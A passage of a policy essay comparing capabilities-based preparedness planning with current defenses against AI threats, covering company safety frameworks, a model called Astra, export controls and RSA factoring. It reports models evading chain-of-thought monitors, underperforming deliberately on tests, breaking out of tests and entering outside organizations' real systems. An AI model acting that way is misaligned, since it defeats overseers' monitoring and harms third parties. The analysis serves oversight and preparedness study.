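Some of the difficulty was unavoidable. A rural county needs fewer ambulances than New York and may reasonably plan to borrow some. But if three counties all plan to borrow from the same neighbor, each can look prepared while the region is short of ambulances. Somebody adding up local reports will miss the shortage unless they also check whether counties are relying on the same ambulances.

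President Barack Obama replaced HSPD-8 on March 30, 2011, less than two weeks after that testimony. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Policy Directive 8 and the National Preparedness System*, the new directive evolved from the old one. The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive/PPD-8* kept the "capabilities-based approach" and again called for a way to track progress. The current system has 32 core capabilities.

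By 2020, grants since 2002 had passed $52 billion. GAO's *National Preparedness* (2020) examined where states and cities had directed $8.3 billion of that money between fiscal 2013 and 2018. They put $7.3 billion, or 88 percent, into preventing terrorism, responding to emergencies, and general functions such as planning, which were also the areas where they rated themselves best prepared. Since 2013, they had consistently rated some other capabilities lowest, including disaster housing and cybersecurity.

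The grants may have worked, which would explain the high ratings in the areas that received the most money. But states and cities were still moving little money toward the weaknesses they had reported. FEMA encouraged them to do so but did not require it. It had known about some of the gaps since 2012 and had not determined what it would take to close them.

FEMA later drafted an investment strategy that estimated the resources needed to address six of 24 national capability gaps. The White House budget office approved it in May 2024, more than 20 years after HSPD-8. GAO reported that FEMA planned to cover the remaining gaps in 2025 and 2026.

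States now set their own targets. In December 2025, GAO compared ten states that had recently suffered disasters and found that the share of response targets each state said it could meet ranged from 12 to 90 percent. These figures are hard to compare because the targets differ. Suppose one state aims to shelter 1,000 people and can do so, while another of the same size aims to shelter 10,000 and can shelter 8,000. Only the first meets its target, although the second is much better prepared.

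To receive certain federal grants, states and local governments must assess their own preparedness every year. A requirement to reach a certain level of preparedness would be harder to enforce and could backfire. Six of the ten states told GAO that federal grants paid for between 42 and 74 percent of their emergency management staff, so a state that lost its grants for poor results would probably do even worse the next year.

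### Defending against an unknown germ

Biodefense planners traditionally worked from a list of known agents, such as anthrax, smallpox, plague and botulinum toxin, and tried to develop a vaccine, drug or test for each. This is threat-based planning applied to biological agents instead of countries. It can produce very good defenses, but each product takes years to develop, and the list grows whenever a new virus appears or somebody alters an old one.

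The alternative is threat-agnostic defense, which should work whoever or whatever causes the harm. The Pentagon promoted it in the 2023 Biodefense Posture Review. Brandi Vann, a senior official in the department's biological defense programs, said in Federal News Network's *How and why DoD has updated its readiness plan for biodefense* that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had ordered the review, the first of its kind, in November 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The department set up a Biodefense Council. According to CPE CBRND, the Pentagon office that buys chemical and biological defenses, the department also wanted commanders and the services to use exercises to find and report capability shortfalls.

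The department had widened its concern beyond deliberate attacks to include accidents and natural outbreaks, but it may still have had a particular country in mind. CSIS's *Biodefense Posture Review Raises Alarms about New Threats* found hints that it was worried about Chinese bioengineering. Rumsfeld's planners had referred just as indirectly in 2001 to a possible competitor in Asia.

War on the Rocks' *The Biodefense Posture Review Needs Focus to Succeed* made the more damaging criticism that the department claimed there were "gaps, seams, and overlaps" in its biodefense work without explaining where they were. FEMA had a similar problem. Planners cannot locate a gap until they have stated what the defense should be able to do.

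#### A vaccine platform

A vaccine platform is a method of making vaccines that manufacturers can reuse for different diseases. The best-known example uses messenger RNA (mRNA) to carry genetic instructions for making one piece of a virus. The recipient's cells make that piece, and the immune system learns to recognize it. For a new virus, the manufacturer changes the instructions and keeps most of the production process.

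The Pentagon had backed this idea long before the review. In 2013 its research agency, DARPA, awarded Moderna up to $25 million to develop mRNA as a quick defense against known and unknown diseases. In January 2020, Moderna and government scientists settled on a COVID-19 vaccine design two days after Chinese researchers published the virus's genome. The first volunteer received the vaccine in March, and American regulators authorized it in December.

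That is the strongest result so far for threat-agnostic biodefense, though the platform was only part of the reason. Scientists had studied related coronaviruses for years, and knew which piece of the virus to use and how to hold it in the right shape. They had no such knowledge for HIV, which still had no vaccine in 2020 after more than three decades of research. Being able to change the instructions quickly helps little when scientists don't know what the instructions should contain. Testing and manufacturing also took most of 2020, while the coronavirus killed well over a million people.

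Federal support for mRNA technology has weakened. In August 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. It argued that the vaccines did not protect well enough against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and influenza, a judgment that many vaccine researchers rejected. The department said it would favor other broad platforms, so it had not gone back to planning for one germ at a time. But a platform can protect people from an unknown disease only if it is maintained until that disease appears.

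#### Botulinum toxin

Botulinum toxin shows why planners still need some products for specific agents. It is a protein that blocks nerve signals to muscles, and its victims can stop breathing within days. A new vaccine would arrive far too late for people already exposed. Sequencing, another broad tool, identifies germs by reading the genetic material in a sample, so it could miss purified toxin, which contains none.

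Doctors need an antitoxin, made of antibodies that bind to this toxin in the blood. In 2013, American regulators licensed one that covers the toxin's seven established types. The antitoxin stops further damage but cannot reverse paralysis that has set in, so some patients need a ventilator for weeks. Ventilators are a broad defense, also useful in a pandemic or after a chemical attack, but a hospital without the antitoxin would need many more of them. The antitoxin has almost no other use and has to be in storage before the attack.

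### Deciding how much to buy

Even a broad capability needs a numerical target, and planners can usually get one only from a specific case. Mass prophylaxis is useful against many diseases, but its deadline came from anthrax, for which antibiotics work best before symptoms begin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention therefore asked large cities to plan to give antibiotics to their whole population within 48 hours.

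A city of a million people can calculate from that figure that it must serve about 20,800 people an hour. If each dispensing site can serve 500 people an hour around the clock, the city needs 42 sites. If the drugs take 12 hours to arrive, only 36 hours remain, and it needs 56. Officials can test these assumptions in an exercise. They also know how many sites are enough for this case, which they could not work out from the term "medical surge" alone.

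DHS had 15 scenarios from which it could have derived figures like this. It used them mostly to decide which capabilities to list, and never finished the measures a jurisdiction would have needed to know when it had enough of each. Preparedness may therefore still be measurable, but DHS's difficulty suggests that a national agency will struggle to set thousands of local targets at once. A few demanding cases with deadlines might be a better place to start.

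Vaccine platforms have a more natural measure, the time from identifying a germ to protecting people against it. But a fast result against a familiar family of viruses may be weak evidence that the platform would be fast against an unfamiliar one. Planners would have to practice on several kinds of germ, including some where scientists know little about what a vaccine should target.

Such tests could also help planners divide money between broad and specific defenses. They could first test the broad tools against each serious case, then buy a specific product where those tools would fail or come too late, as they would with botulinum toxin. This should require fewer products than trying to match every known agent. As with Davis's scorecard, somebody would still have to set the budget.

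## How defenses against AI threats are planned now

No single department plans society's defense against AI threats. The companies that build the most capable models decide how to test and restrict them. Governments limit what some countries can buy, and researchers have begun to work out how the rest of society could better withstand an attack. The companies plan mostly around capabilities, while governments have often planned against named rivals.

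### How quickly dangerous abilities spread

Access to powerful AI is getting cheaper very quickly, which makes it harder for defenders to plan against each organization that has it. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $100,000 today would cost about $7,700 in a year and $600 in two. Some costs have fallen faster. In January 2025, a score of 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, about 750 times less.

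These are only the costs of running a model, and an attack takes more than a model with a high test score. Somebody who wants to spread a disease still needs a laboratory and materials. The developer of a cheap model can also refuse dangerous requests and close accounts, as long as people use the model through the developer's own service.

Developers lose that control when they release an open-weight model. They publish its trained parameters, or weights, so anyone with the hardware can run the model and alter it, for instance by training it to stop refusing harmful requests. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the leading models by about three months on average. The best are now Chinese and still trail by some months. The lag could be longer for a particular skill, such as designing a toxin. But a company that restricts a new ability can probably keep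 it out of general circulation for months rather than years, and after that nobody can list the people who have it.

### Capability thresholds

The AI companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework built on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability in a model that trigger predetermined safeguards. Their reasoning is close to Rumsfeld's in 2001. They do not know who will try to misuse a model, but they can test what it would enable that person to do.

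OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the use of AI to speed up AI research. In each area, OpenAI defines a High and a Critical threshold. A model that reaches High must have safeguards against the relevant harm before release, and one that reaches Critical must also have them during development. OpenAI chose areas where it could trace a path to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

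OpenAI also had to be able to measure the ability in question. Neither a model's ability to help with nuclear weapons nor its ability to copy itself and resist shutdown met all of OpenAI's criteria, so OpenAI put both on a list for further research, with less definite obligations. The rule is sensible for a system that depends on tests, but it means that which dangers get safeguards depends partly on which tests are available. Similarly, most Pentagon studies in 2004 dealt with conventional war because accepted models existed for it.

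Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has comparable thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, and an exploratory one for models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behavior. Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" to warn its testers that a model may soon reach one of the main thresholds. In April 2026 it added lower thresholds for some kinds of harm that would be significant but not severe.

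For each threshold, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists what the company plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The standard it recommends for the industry is stricter. A developer whose models could automate AI research would have to make a strong case that even its own chief executive could not use those models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard if other companies ignore it.

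*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research group GovAI, recounts that under the first version of the policy, Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic weakened this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one company paused while others went ahead, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a reasonable concern, but the change makes the safeguards depend on what competitors do as well as on what a model can do. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

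### Which attackers the companies have in mind

All three companies describe types of attacker, but none ties its thresholds to a named country or group. The table compares their thresholds for help with biological weapons. It omits the higher thresholds that Anthropic and OpenAI set for new kinds of weapon.

| Company | Ability that crosses the threshold | Assumed attacker | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
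| Anthropic | Significant help in making and using a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | Someone with basic technical training, such as a science degree | No stated baseline |
| OpenAI | Meaningful help in creating a known threat | A novice with a basic relevant background | The tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Help that adds to expected harm on a severe scale | Someone with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI |

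The companies have to describe an attacker because the value of help depends on who receives it. A student could learn a great deal from instructions that a weapons scientist already knows. Anthropic therefore has a separate threshold for well-funded teams that include people with recent PhDs. A model crosses this threshold if such a team could use the model in place of a specialist they would otherwise need to recruit from the few hundred leading ones. Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern", meaning the account of who might cause harm with a model and how.

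Assumptions about attackers also affect how securely a company stores its model weights. Google DeepMind recommends only moderately strong security for a model that could help with biological weapons, partly because the people it would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it. This reasoning is sound if the thief intends to use the model, but weaker if a skilled thief steals the weights and publishes them.

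Sometimes the model itself is the suspected attacker. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) analyzes at length how a model might work against the people who run it. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, but lists among its limitations that it may underestimate those abilities. Studying threats in this way does not make the frameworks threat-based, because Davis's planners also studied threats in order to choose capabilities.

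### How Astra crossed a threshold

In 2026, OpenAI took a model called Astra from a first warning to public release in four weeks, publishing its reasoning as it went. The relevant threshold was "Critical" for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. When OpenAI defined this threshold, it had not decided which safeguards would be enough at that level, and its rule was to halt further development until it had.

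On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. Without waiting for a firm result, it tightened security, monitored the model for risky actions during training and testing, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new rules.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on August 18. The company had paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. The threshold was one reason, and another was that other OpenAI models had recently broken out of a test and into another company's systems. Monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored work. If the monitors reported a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause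 the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

OpenAI had firmer evidence by September 1, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100 percent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of those flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. In that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

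OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the threshold. This was partly a judgment, because the threshold refers to "many" systems and the attacks OpenAI described were on browser software and one operating system. If OpenAI was wrong, it erred on the side of caution.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3 and initially reserved the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers. It had also tried to make the model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's rules. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests for hacking help, compared with 59 percent for the previous model. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have an almost 60 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation illustrates why OpenAI cannot rely on refusals alone. The company also scans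 exchanges and watches risky accounts.

Another defense, OpenAI's monitoring of the model's chain of thought (the text in which it works through a problem), had become weaker. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could sometimes evade the monitors during sabotage tasks when testers pushed it to. It could also deliberately do badly on tests without being caught. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient as a whole because Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules. But the company had worked out what safeguards a Critical model needed only once it had one, and it also decided for itself whether they were sufficient.

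### Forecasts and outside checks

A company can also decide that it has met a threshold before any model has the relevant ability. Anthropic's threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress applies if the company observes or expects such an acceleration and automated research is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, a combined measure of computing power and efficiency normally grows ninefold in a year. Doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one and multiply the measure by 81.

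*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 filing in which Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on its overall progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true. Acting on a forecast gives a company more time to prepare, but outsiders can't check a forecast as easily as they can repeat a test on a released model.

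Outside checks are limited in other ways too. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter commentary, welcomed the company's new lower thresholds but found that the company still relied on internal judgment, with limited outside accountability. Anthropic requires an outside review only when a risk report covers a model past the company's AI research threshold and the public version leaves out important information, though its oversight trust can request one in other cases.

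Governments have begun to build on the frameworks, which GovAI described as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements.

### Measures against named states and known misusers

The clearest threat-based measure is the US restriction, in place since October 2022, on selling China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Officials justified it largely by what China's armed forces might do with AI, so protecting civilians from AI attacks was at most a secondary purpose.

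Because the chip export controls target a specific opponent, officials can list the chips and buyers they cover and look for smuggling. The controls do little about an attacker who downloads an existing model. Chinese companies have also produced the best open-weight models despite the controls, although those models might be even better without the restrictions. The policy can change quickly. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, one of its more powerful chips, to approved Chinese customers.

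AI companies look for people who misuse their models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese government had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organizations, a few of them successfully. McPhillips (2026) reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the company had blocked multiple accounts whose activity could have supported bioweapons development. Intent can be hard to judge in these cases because a vaccine researcher and someone developing a bioweapon may ask some of the same questions.

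These reports are good evidence of how real attackers behave, but they cover only people who used a monitored service and got caught. They omit anyone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer. Google DeepMind considers the record of past misuse when deciding how strong its safeguards should be, so a lack of recorded attempts could justify weaker ones. That would be a mistake if the attackers had moved to models that nobody monitors.

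Companies also build defenses against a single kind of misuse. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate AI systems that check conversations, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. A narrow filter like this can be strong where it operates, but Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that Anthropic had left the filters off for contractors for 11 months. The contractors were probably unlikely attackers. The larger problem is that the company's published account of its defenses had been too favorable, and in August it downgraded its February verdict.

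### Preparing society to cope

Another approach assumes that some attackers will get a dangerous model whatever companies and governments do. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how well a country could withstand the results. Its indicators fall into three groups. Vulnerability covers conditions that make harm more likely or worse, such as poor public health or heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity is the ability to respond right after an attack, for example with medical stockpiles and trained emergency crews. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA so that suppliers don't unknowingly provide the parts of a dangerous virus.

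Gandhi and colleagues tried the method on Australia, using public data on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. They suggested that the country might need better medical supply chains, screening of chemical and biological purchases, and stronger cybersecurity in government. But they could not determine whether Australia was prepared enough, because they had no agreed standard and no comparable scores for other countries. FEMA had the same problem with its target capabilities. Many of the Australian figures came from international rankings, and a country can rank near the top and still be badly prepared.

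Some of the indicators are also indirect. Gandhi and colleagues suggested estimating how many cybersecurity professionals a country has by counting its users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The time hospitals and water companies take to install an urgent security update would be a better indicator of whether they could withstand an attack.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that governments could not keep a dangerous ability confined to a few companies for long without very intrusive controls. Toner said they should instead use the "adaptation buffer", the time between when a leading model first shows an ability and when that ability becomes widely available. For biological weapons, for example, they could use this time to improve DNA screening and outbreak detection.

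Capability thresholds can be useful even if the safeguards attached to them eventually fail, because crossing one marks the start of the buffer. The open-weight lag gives a rough estimate of the buffer's length. If open-weight models follow Astra after the usual few months, defenders may already have used much of their time to prepare for its hacking abilities. Programmers can fix a serious flaw in a few months, but few governments can build a disease surveillance network that fast. The buffer is therefore most useful for finishing preparations already under way.

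This makes it important to know what to fund before any warning. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* describes research on "no regret" investments, which would benefit society whether or not a new AI risk appears. Replacing outdated hospital software would probably qualify, since ordinary criminals already attack it. The idea helps planners deal with uncertainty about attackers, but they still need to set priorities. It also favors general improvements over products with a single use. The botulinum antitoxin would not qualify in any year without an attack, although it has no substitute.

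*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, recommends that the federal government build the ability to notice new AI risks, change policy quickly, and respond to incidents. It proposes giving more money and authority to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government office that tests AI models. The government would also protect whistleblowers at AI companies and prepare a plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary cooperation fails. Officials would write contingency plans for several AI scenarios and practice their response with companies.

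Most of this spending would go to information and coordination. Both would help in almost any incident and are cheap compared with hospitals or new software. But an official who learns of an attack quickly still needs the means to respond, and the proposals do less to provide them. The proposals would combine well with Gandhi and colleagues' indicators, which at least cover stockpiles and trained staff.

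### Restrict the models or harden society?

Most people in this debate want both to restrict models and to harden society. They disagree about which should get additional funding and the most political effort.

The best argument for hardening is that restrictions on AI systems become less effective over time. Bernardi and colleagues (2024), whose work Gandhi and colleagues built on, argued that changing what AI systems can do will work less well as training gets cheaper and more developers release powerful systems without safeguards. Google DeepMind accepts part of this argument, acknowledging that its security recommendations will have limited value to society unless the whole field applies them. By contrast, secure software makes a hospital safer whichever model an attacker uses, and safer from attackers who use no AI.

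Restrictions also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted its limits on Astra would keep agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to fix their own weaknesses. If attackers get an equally capable open-weight model a few months later, those defenders will have lost some of the time they needed to prepare.

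The case for restriction is strongest where society cannot adapt quickly and a single failure could be disastrous. OpenAI's framework warns that a new pathogen could kill millions of people and that society has few safeguards against one. Vaccines against COVID-19 took most of 2020 to reach the public, even though scientists had a head start. Delaying the spread of the ability to create such a pathogen by even several months could therefore be valuable. Restrictions also protect countries that cannot afford to harden their own hospitals and networks. They still stop the many people who would misuse a convenient service but lack the skill or patience to run and alter an open-weight model.

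Hardening is also an incomplete defense when a model acts against its own developer. The developer can monitor the model and limit its network access before it does any damage, whereas a hospital or bank can only defend itself after the model has escaped.

The right balance probably differs by type of harm. Once programmers have fixed a software flaw, they can copy the fix to millions of computers at almost no cost. That favors briefly restricting a new ability so that defenders can use it first. OpenAI planned something like this for Astra, widening access for defenders after the first group of testers. Google DeepMind likewise recommends only moderate security for models that help with cyberattacks, partly because it expects automated defenses and "social adaptation" to reduce the harm if someone steals one. But it is counting on other people to do that work, and many hospitals and small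 companies are slow to install fixes.

The case for longer restrictions is stronger in biology, because vaccines and hospital beds cannot be copied like software. Such restrictions would last only if open-weight developers cooperated. If they do not, governments will need to start the slow preparations before a model crosses the threshold.

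## What carries over to AI and what does not

Hardly anyone has applied the Pentagon's planning method directly to AI. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, August 2026), the main attempt, tried the method on a small scale. Most of the comparison is therefore an analogy, and it holds only where AI defense resembles the military planners' situation. They expected to predict what weapons they would face better than who would use them, had to order equipment years before a war, and worked for a defense secretary who could set priorities.

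### A trial on AI crises

Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those at the top. Mengesha and colleagues think this works badly for AI because experts disagree so widely about what will happen and when. The British security risk assessment, for example, leaves out emerging dangers that are more than two years away or that officials judge less likely than once in 100,000 years. Pandemic influenza topped the British register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19.

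The researchers chose four kinds of crisis: biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control over an AI system, and the use of AI to concentrate power. For each kind, they picked three yes-or-no questions and looked for a scenario to fit each combination of answers. For cyberattacks, they asked whether anyone intended the harm, whether access to the AI was concentrated or widespread, and whether the AI acted without human approval. A planner who fills in every combination has to consider an attack that nobody intended, which a list of enemies would omit. They wanted to avoid the bias toward terrorism in the Department of Homeland Security's scenarios.

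They defined a capability as an action a government can apply to a target, such as containing a deployed model. They listed 65 capabilities and rated 13 of them against their scenarios. For each capability and scenario, they judged whether the capability would help, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They concluded that governments would generally have to prepare 12 of the 13 in advance. In the most demanding loss-of-control scenarios, the response would fail if any one of 12 capabilities was missing.

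The researchers rated the capabilities themselves, each at most twice, so their numbers illustrate the method more than they measure anyone's preparedness. The method also leaves out costs, and Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that it ranks priorities but doesn't show how to divide money among them. The Pentagon and Homeland Security programs both struggled most with dividing the money. The researchers gave every scenario equal weight to avoid relying on forecasts, but they concede that the mix of scenarios then acts as hidden weights. A team that wrote twice as many cyber scenarios would make cyber defenses look more important.

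### Foreseeing what AI will be able to do

In 2001 the Pentagon's planners believed they could foresee what kinds of weapons future enemies would have, even if they could not foresee who those enemies would be. AI abilities are harder to foresee because they change much faster than weapons programs do.

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of expert-level questions from many disciplines. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8 percent on the full set. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its Claude Fable 5.2 model had scored 74.2 percent. The newer model could use tools, which accounts for some of the difference. Even so, the rise took 22 months, and the Pentagon could take longer than that to approve a requirement through JCIDS.

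An exam score is also a poor measure of danger. A planner can work out which cities a missile can reach from its range, but a hospital can't work out whether a model can break into its network from the model's score on difficult questions. Participants in a January 2026 discussion published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) noted a persistent gap between the usual measures of AI progress and the abilities that matter most for national security. Gandhi and colleagues add that tests of a model alone have limited power to predict risk, because the harm depends partly on where and how people use the model.

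So the 2001 assumption carries over only in part. Planners can list kinds of harm that AI might cause, but they will probably misjudge when a model will be able to cause them, and they may not foresee some abilities at all. They can be more confident about what the defender needs, because a city needs clean water and a hospital needs its patient records whatever the models of 2028 can do. Mengesha and colleagues similarly argue that it is easier to work out what a government must be able to do in many possible futures than to compare how likely those futures are. This favors starting from the defender's missions, as Davis did, rather than from a list of enemy weapons.

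### Old encryption keys

Encryption is the best example of a defense that people could plan without knowing the attacker. In RSA, a widely used encryption method, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who can work out the primes can read messages sent to the key's owner or forge the owner's signature. Longer keys are harder to break.

The public record for numbers set as RSA challenges stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reported that Eric Lu announced the factors of an 862-bit number on September 3. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude and published the two primes in *RSA-896* (2026). AI coding agents helped with both records by adapting existing software to run on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also run AI models. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*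 (Eisele, 2026) put the second effort at ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or roughly 1,100 GPUs running the whole time.

Many older devices still use 1,024-bit keys. For the best known factoring method, the work needed to factor a number N grows roughly as

exp[1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)]

By this formula, a 1,024-bit key is about 30 times as hard to break as an 896-bit one, which implies some 900 GPU-years, or a little over a month for an organization with 10,000 GPUs. This estimate is rough because it ignores limits on memory and communication between machines. But it fits a warning from Weis, described in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026), that many organizations with large GPU fleets could now break such keys. *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November, the agents and the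 cryptographers working with them further reduced the resources these attacks need.

Keys of 2,048 bits remain secure against these methods. They are about 35 billion times as hard to break as the 896-bit number, according to the formula. Not every impressive AI result in cryptography creates a new danger. *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that another Anthropic result that autumn was theoretical and would not threaten today's encryption.

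Replacing a short RSA key with a longer one works equally well against a criminal, a foreign spy or an AI system. McPherrin (2026), in *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, noted that the system that secures websites dropped 1,024-bit keys more than a decade ago. The people who made that decision didn't have to predict AI coding agents, only that somebody would eventually have enough computing power to break those keys.

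Cryptographers had an unusual advantage, though, because they knew which quantity to increase and could calculate how much was enough. Few other defenses against AI have such a quantity. The owner of an old device still has to consider attackers when deciding how urgently to replace it. An attacker with 10,000 GPUs might spend a month trying to break the key that protects a company's software updates, but probably not the key in one office printer.

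### How long defenders need

Lead times are a problem for the armed forces and a worse one for AI defenders, because the threat can change within months while many defenses take as long as ever to put in place.

Even replacing a short key can be slow. McPherrin found that the Netscape browser shipped in March 1999 with 512-bit keys that it trusted to authenticate websites. Researchers publicly factored a 512-bit number later that year, but Netscape did not remove the keys until 2002, although the fix required only a change to one company's software, using existing technology. Finding and training people takes longer. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (O'Brien, Williams and colleagues) warns that the US government does not have enough AI security specialists for a national security crisis, and cannot hire outside experts and give them security clearances as quickly as a crisis would demand.

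These delays are a good reason to prepare before anyone can name the attacker, but also a reason not to copy the Pentagon's procedures. JCIDS took an average of 319 days to approve an initial proposal. If open-weight models trail the leading ones by about three months, an ability that was new when an official submitted a proposal would have been downloadable for more than half a year by the time of approval. Officials could save time by approving a goal once, such as how quickly a hospital must recover its records, and letting the hospital change its methods without asking again. Davis left the choice of method open for a different reason, but the practice also suits a fast-moving threat.

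Some defenses do speed up along with the threat. Programmers can use AI to find and fix flaws in their own software, and an AI developer can shut down a model it runs itself. According to *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), President Trump ordered the Treasury in June 2026 to lead a clearinghouse that would coordinate the search for software flaws and prioritize repairs.

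### Harm without an enemy

Military planners care who the enemy is partly because they hope to deter it. A government can threaten to retaliate against another state. It is much less likely to deter a person it cannot identify, and it cannot deter an accident at all.

Several of the most serious AI incidents of 2026 were accidents of this kind. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three cases in which a model had gained unauthorized access to an outside organization's real systems. The company had disclosed a fourth case by September 9.

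The tests measured hacking ability. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left them online. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment, and signed an agreement with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation.

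Three break-ins in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. At that rate, a million similar runs would produce about 21, so a developer that tests on a large scale cannot dismiss them as freak events. Correcting the setup would not prevent every such incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a Claude model took unauthorized actions online after testers deliberately gave it internet access.

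No threat-based plan would have listed a safety test as a threat, but the organizations whose systems the models entered needed the same protection as they would against a criminal intruder. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar argued that the cybersecurity fundamentals of the past three decades still determine the outcome of such incidents. McKerchar was writing for Sophos, which sells cybersecurity products, but the point is sound because security measures work the same way whatever the intruder's motives.

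Knowing who or what caused an incident matters more for preventing the next one than for responding to the current one. When a test causes an incident, only the developer and its testing partners can correct how they run tests, and they need to know that the test was the cause. GAO found the same division between response and prevention in homeland security.

In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI accidents to become a normal part of life. The paper builds on Charles Perrow's argument that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Companies are now adding AI agents to such systems. If Jackson is right, protection that works whether or not harm is intended will be useful every year, unlike a weapon that the armed forces may never fire. That makes the protection easier to justify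 to people who doubt the more extreme forecasts.

The accidents are also a reason not to plan only for the worst AI imaginable. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* recommends comparing rival strategies because nobody can know how AI will develop. A planner who followed only the title could make a superintelligent AI another bounding threat. Such an AI might be the worst case for skill but a poor guide to frequent small accidents.

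### Nobody in charge of the whole budget

The Secretary of Defense has one budget for the armed forces, subject to Congress, yet successive secretaries found it hard to make the services rank their needs. AI defense has no equivalent official, and thousands of hospitals and utilities buy their own equipment. Jackson rightly thinks that individuals, companies, infrastructure operators and every level of government can help build resilience, but this leaves open who should pay for what.

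Britain has gone further than most countries, examining 23 government capabilities for responding to emergencies in its 2026 National Capabilities Assessment. Mengesha and colleagues found that no British body was responsible for working out what capabilities an AI crisis would require across departments. They recommend naming a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance, which would cost little. But the lead institution would not necessarily control spending on preparation.

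The military analogy is weakest here. A national plan for what every hospital should buy would probably repeat the trouble DHS had with its list of target capabilities. Governments could borrow a narrower idea from Davis, who wanted the secretary of defense to concentrate on what the military services would not do on their own. A bank already has good reasons to protect its accounts, but it has little reason to pay for disease surveillance or the security of free software that everyone uses, so public money would do more in those two areas. Individual owners can then use capabilities-based planning for their own systems, where someone controls the budget.

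### A water utility as an example

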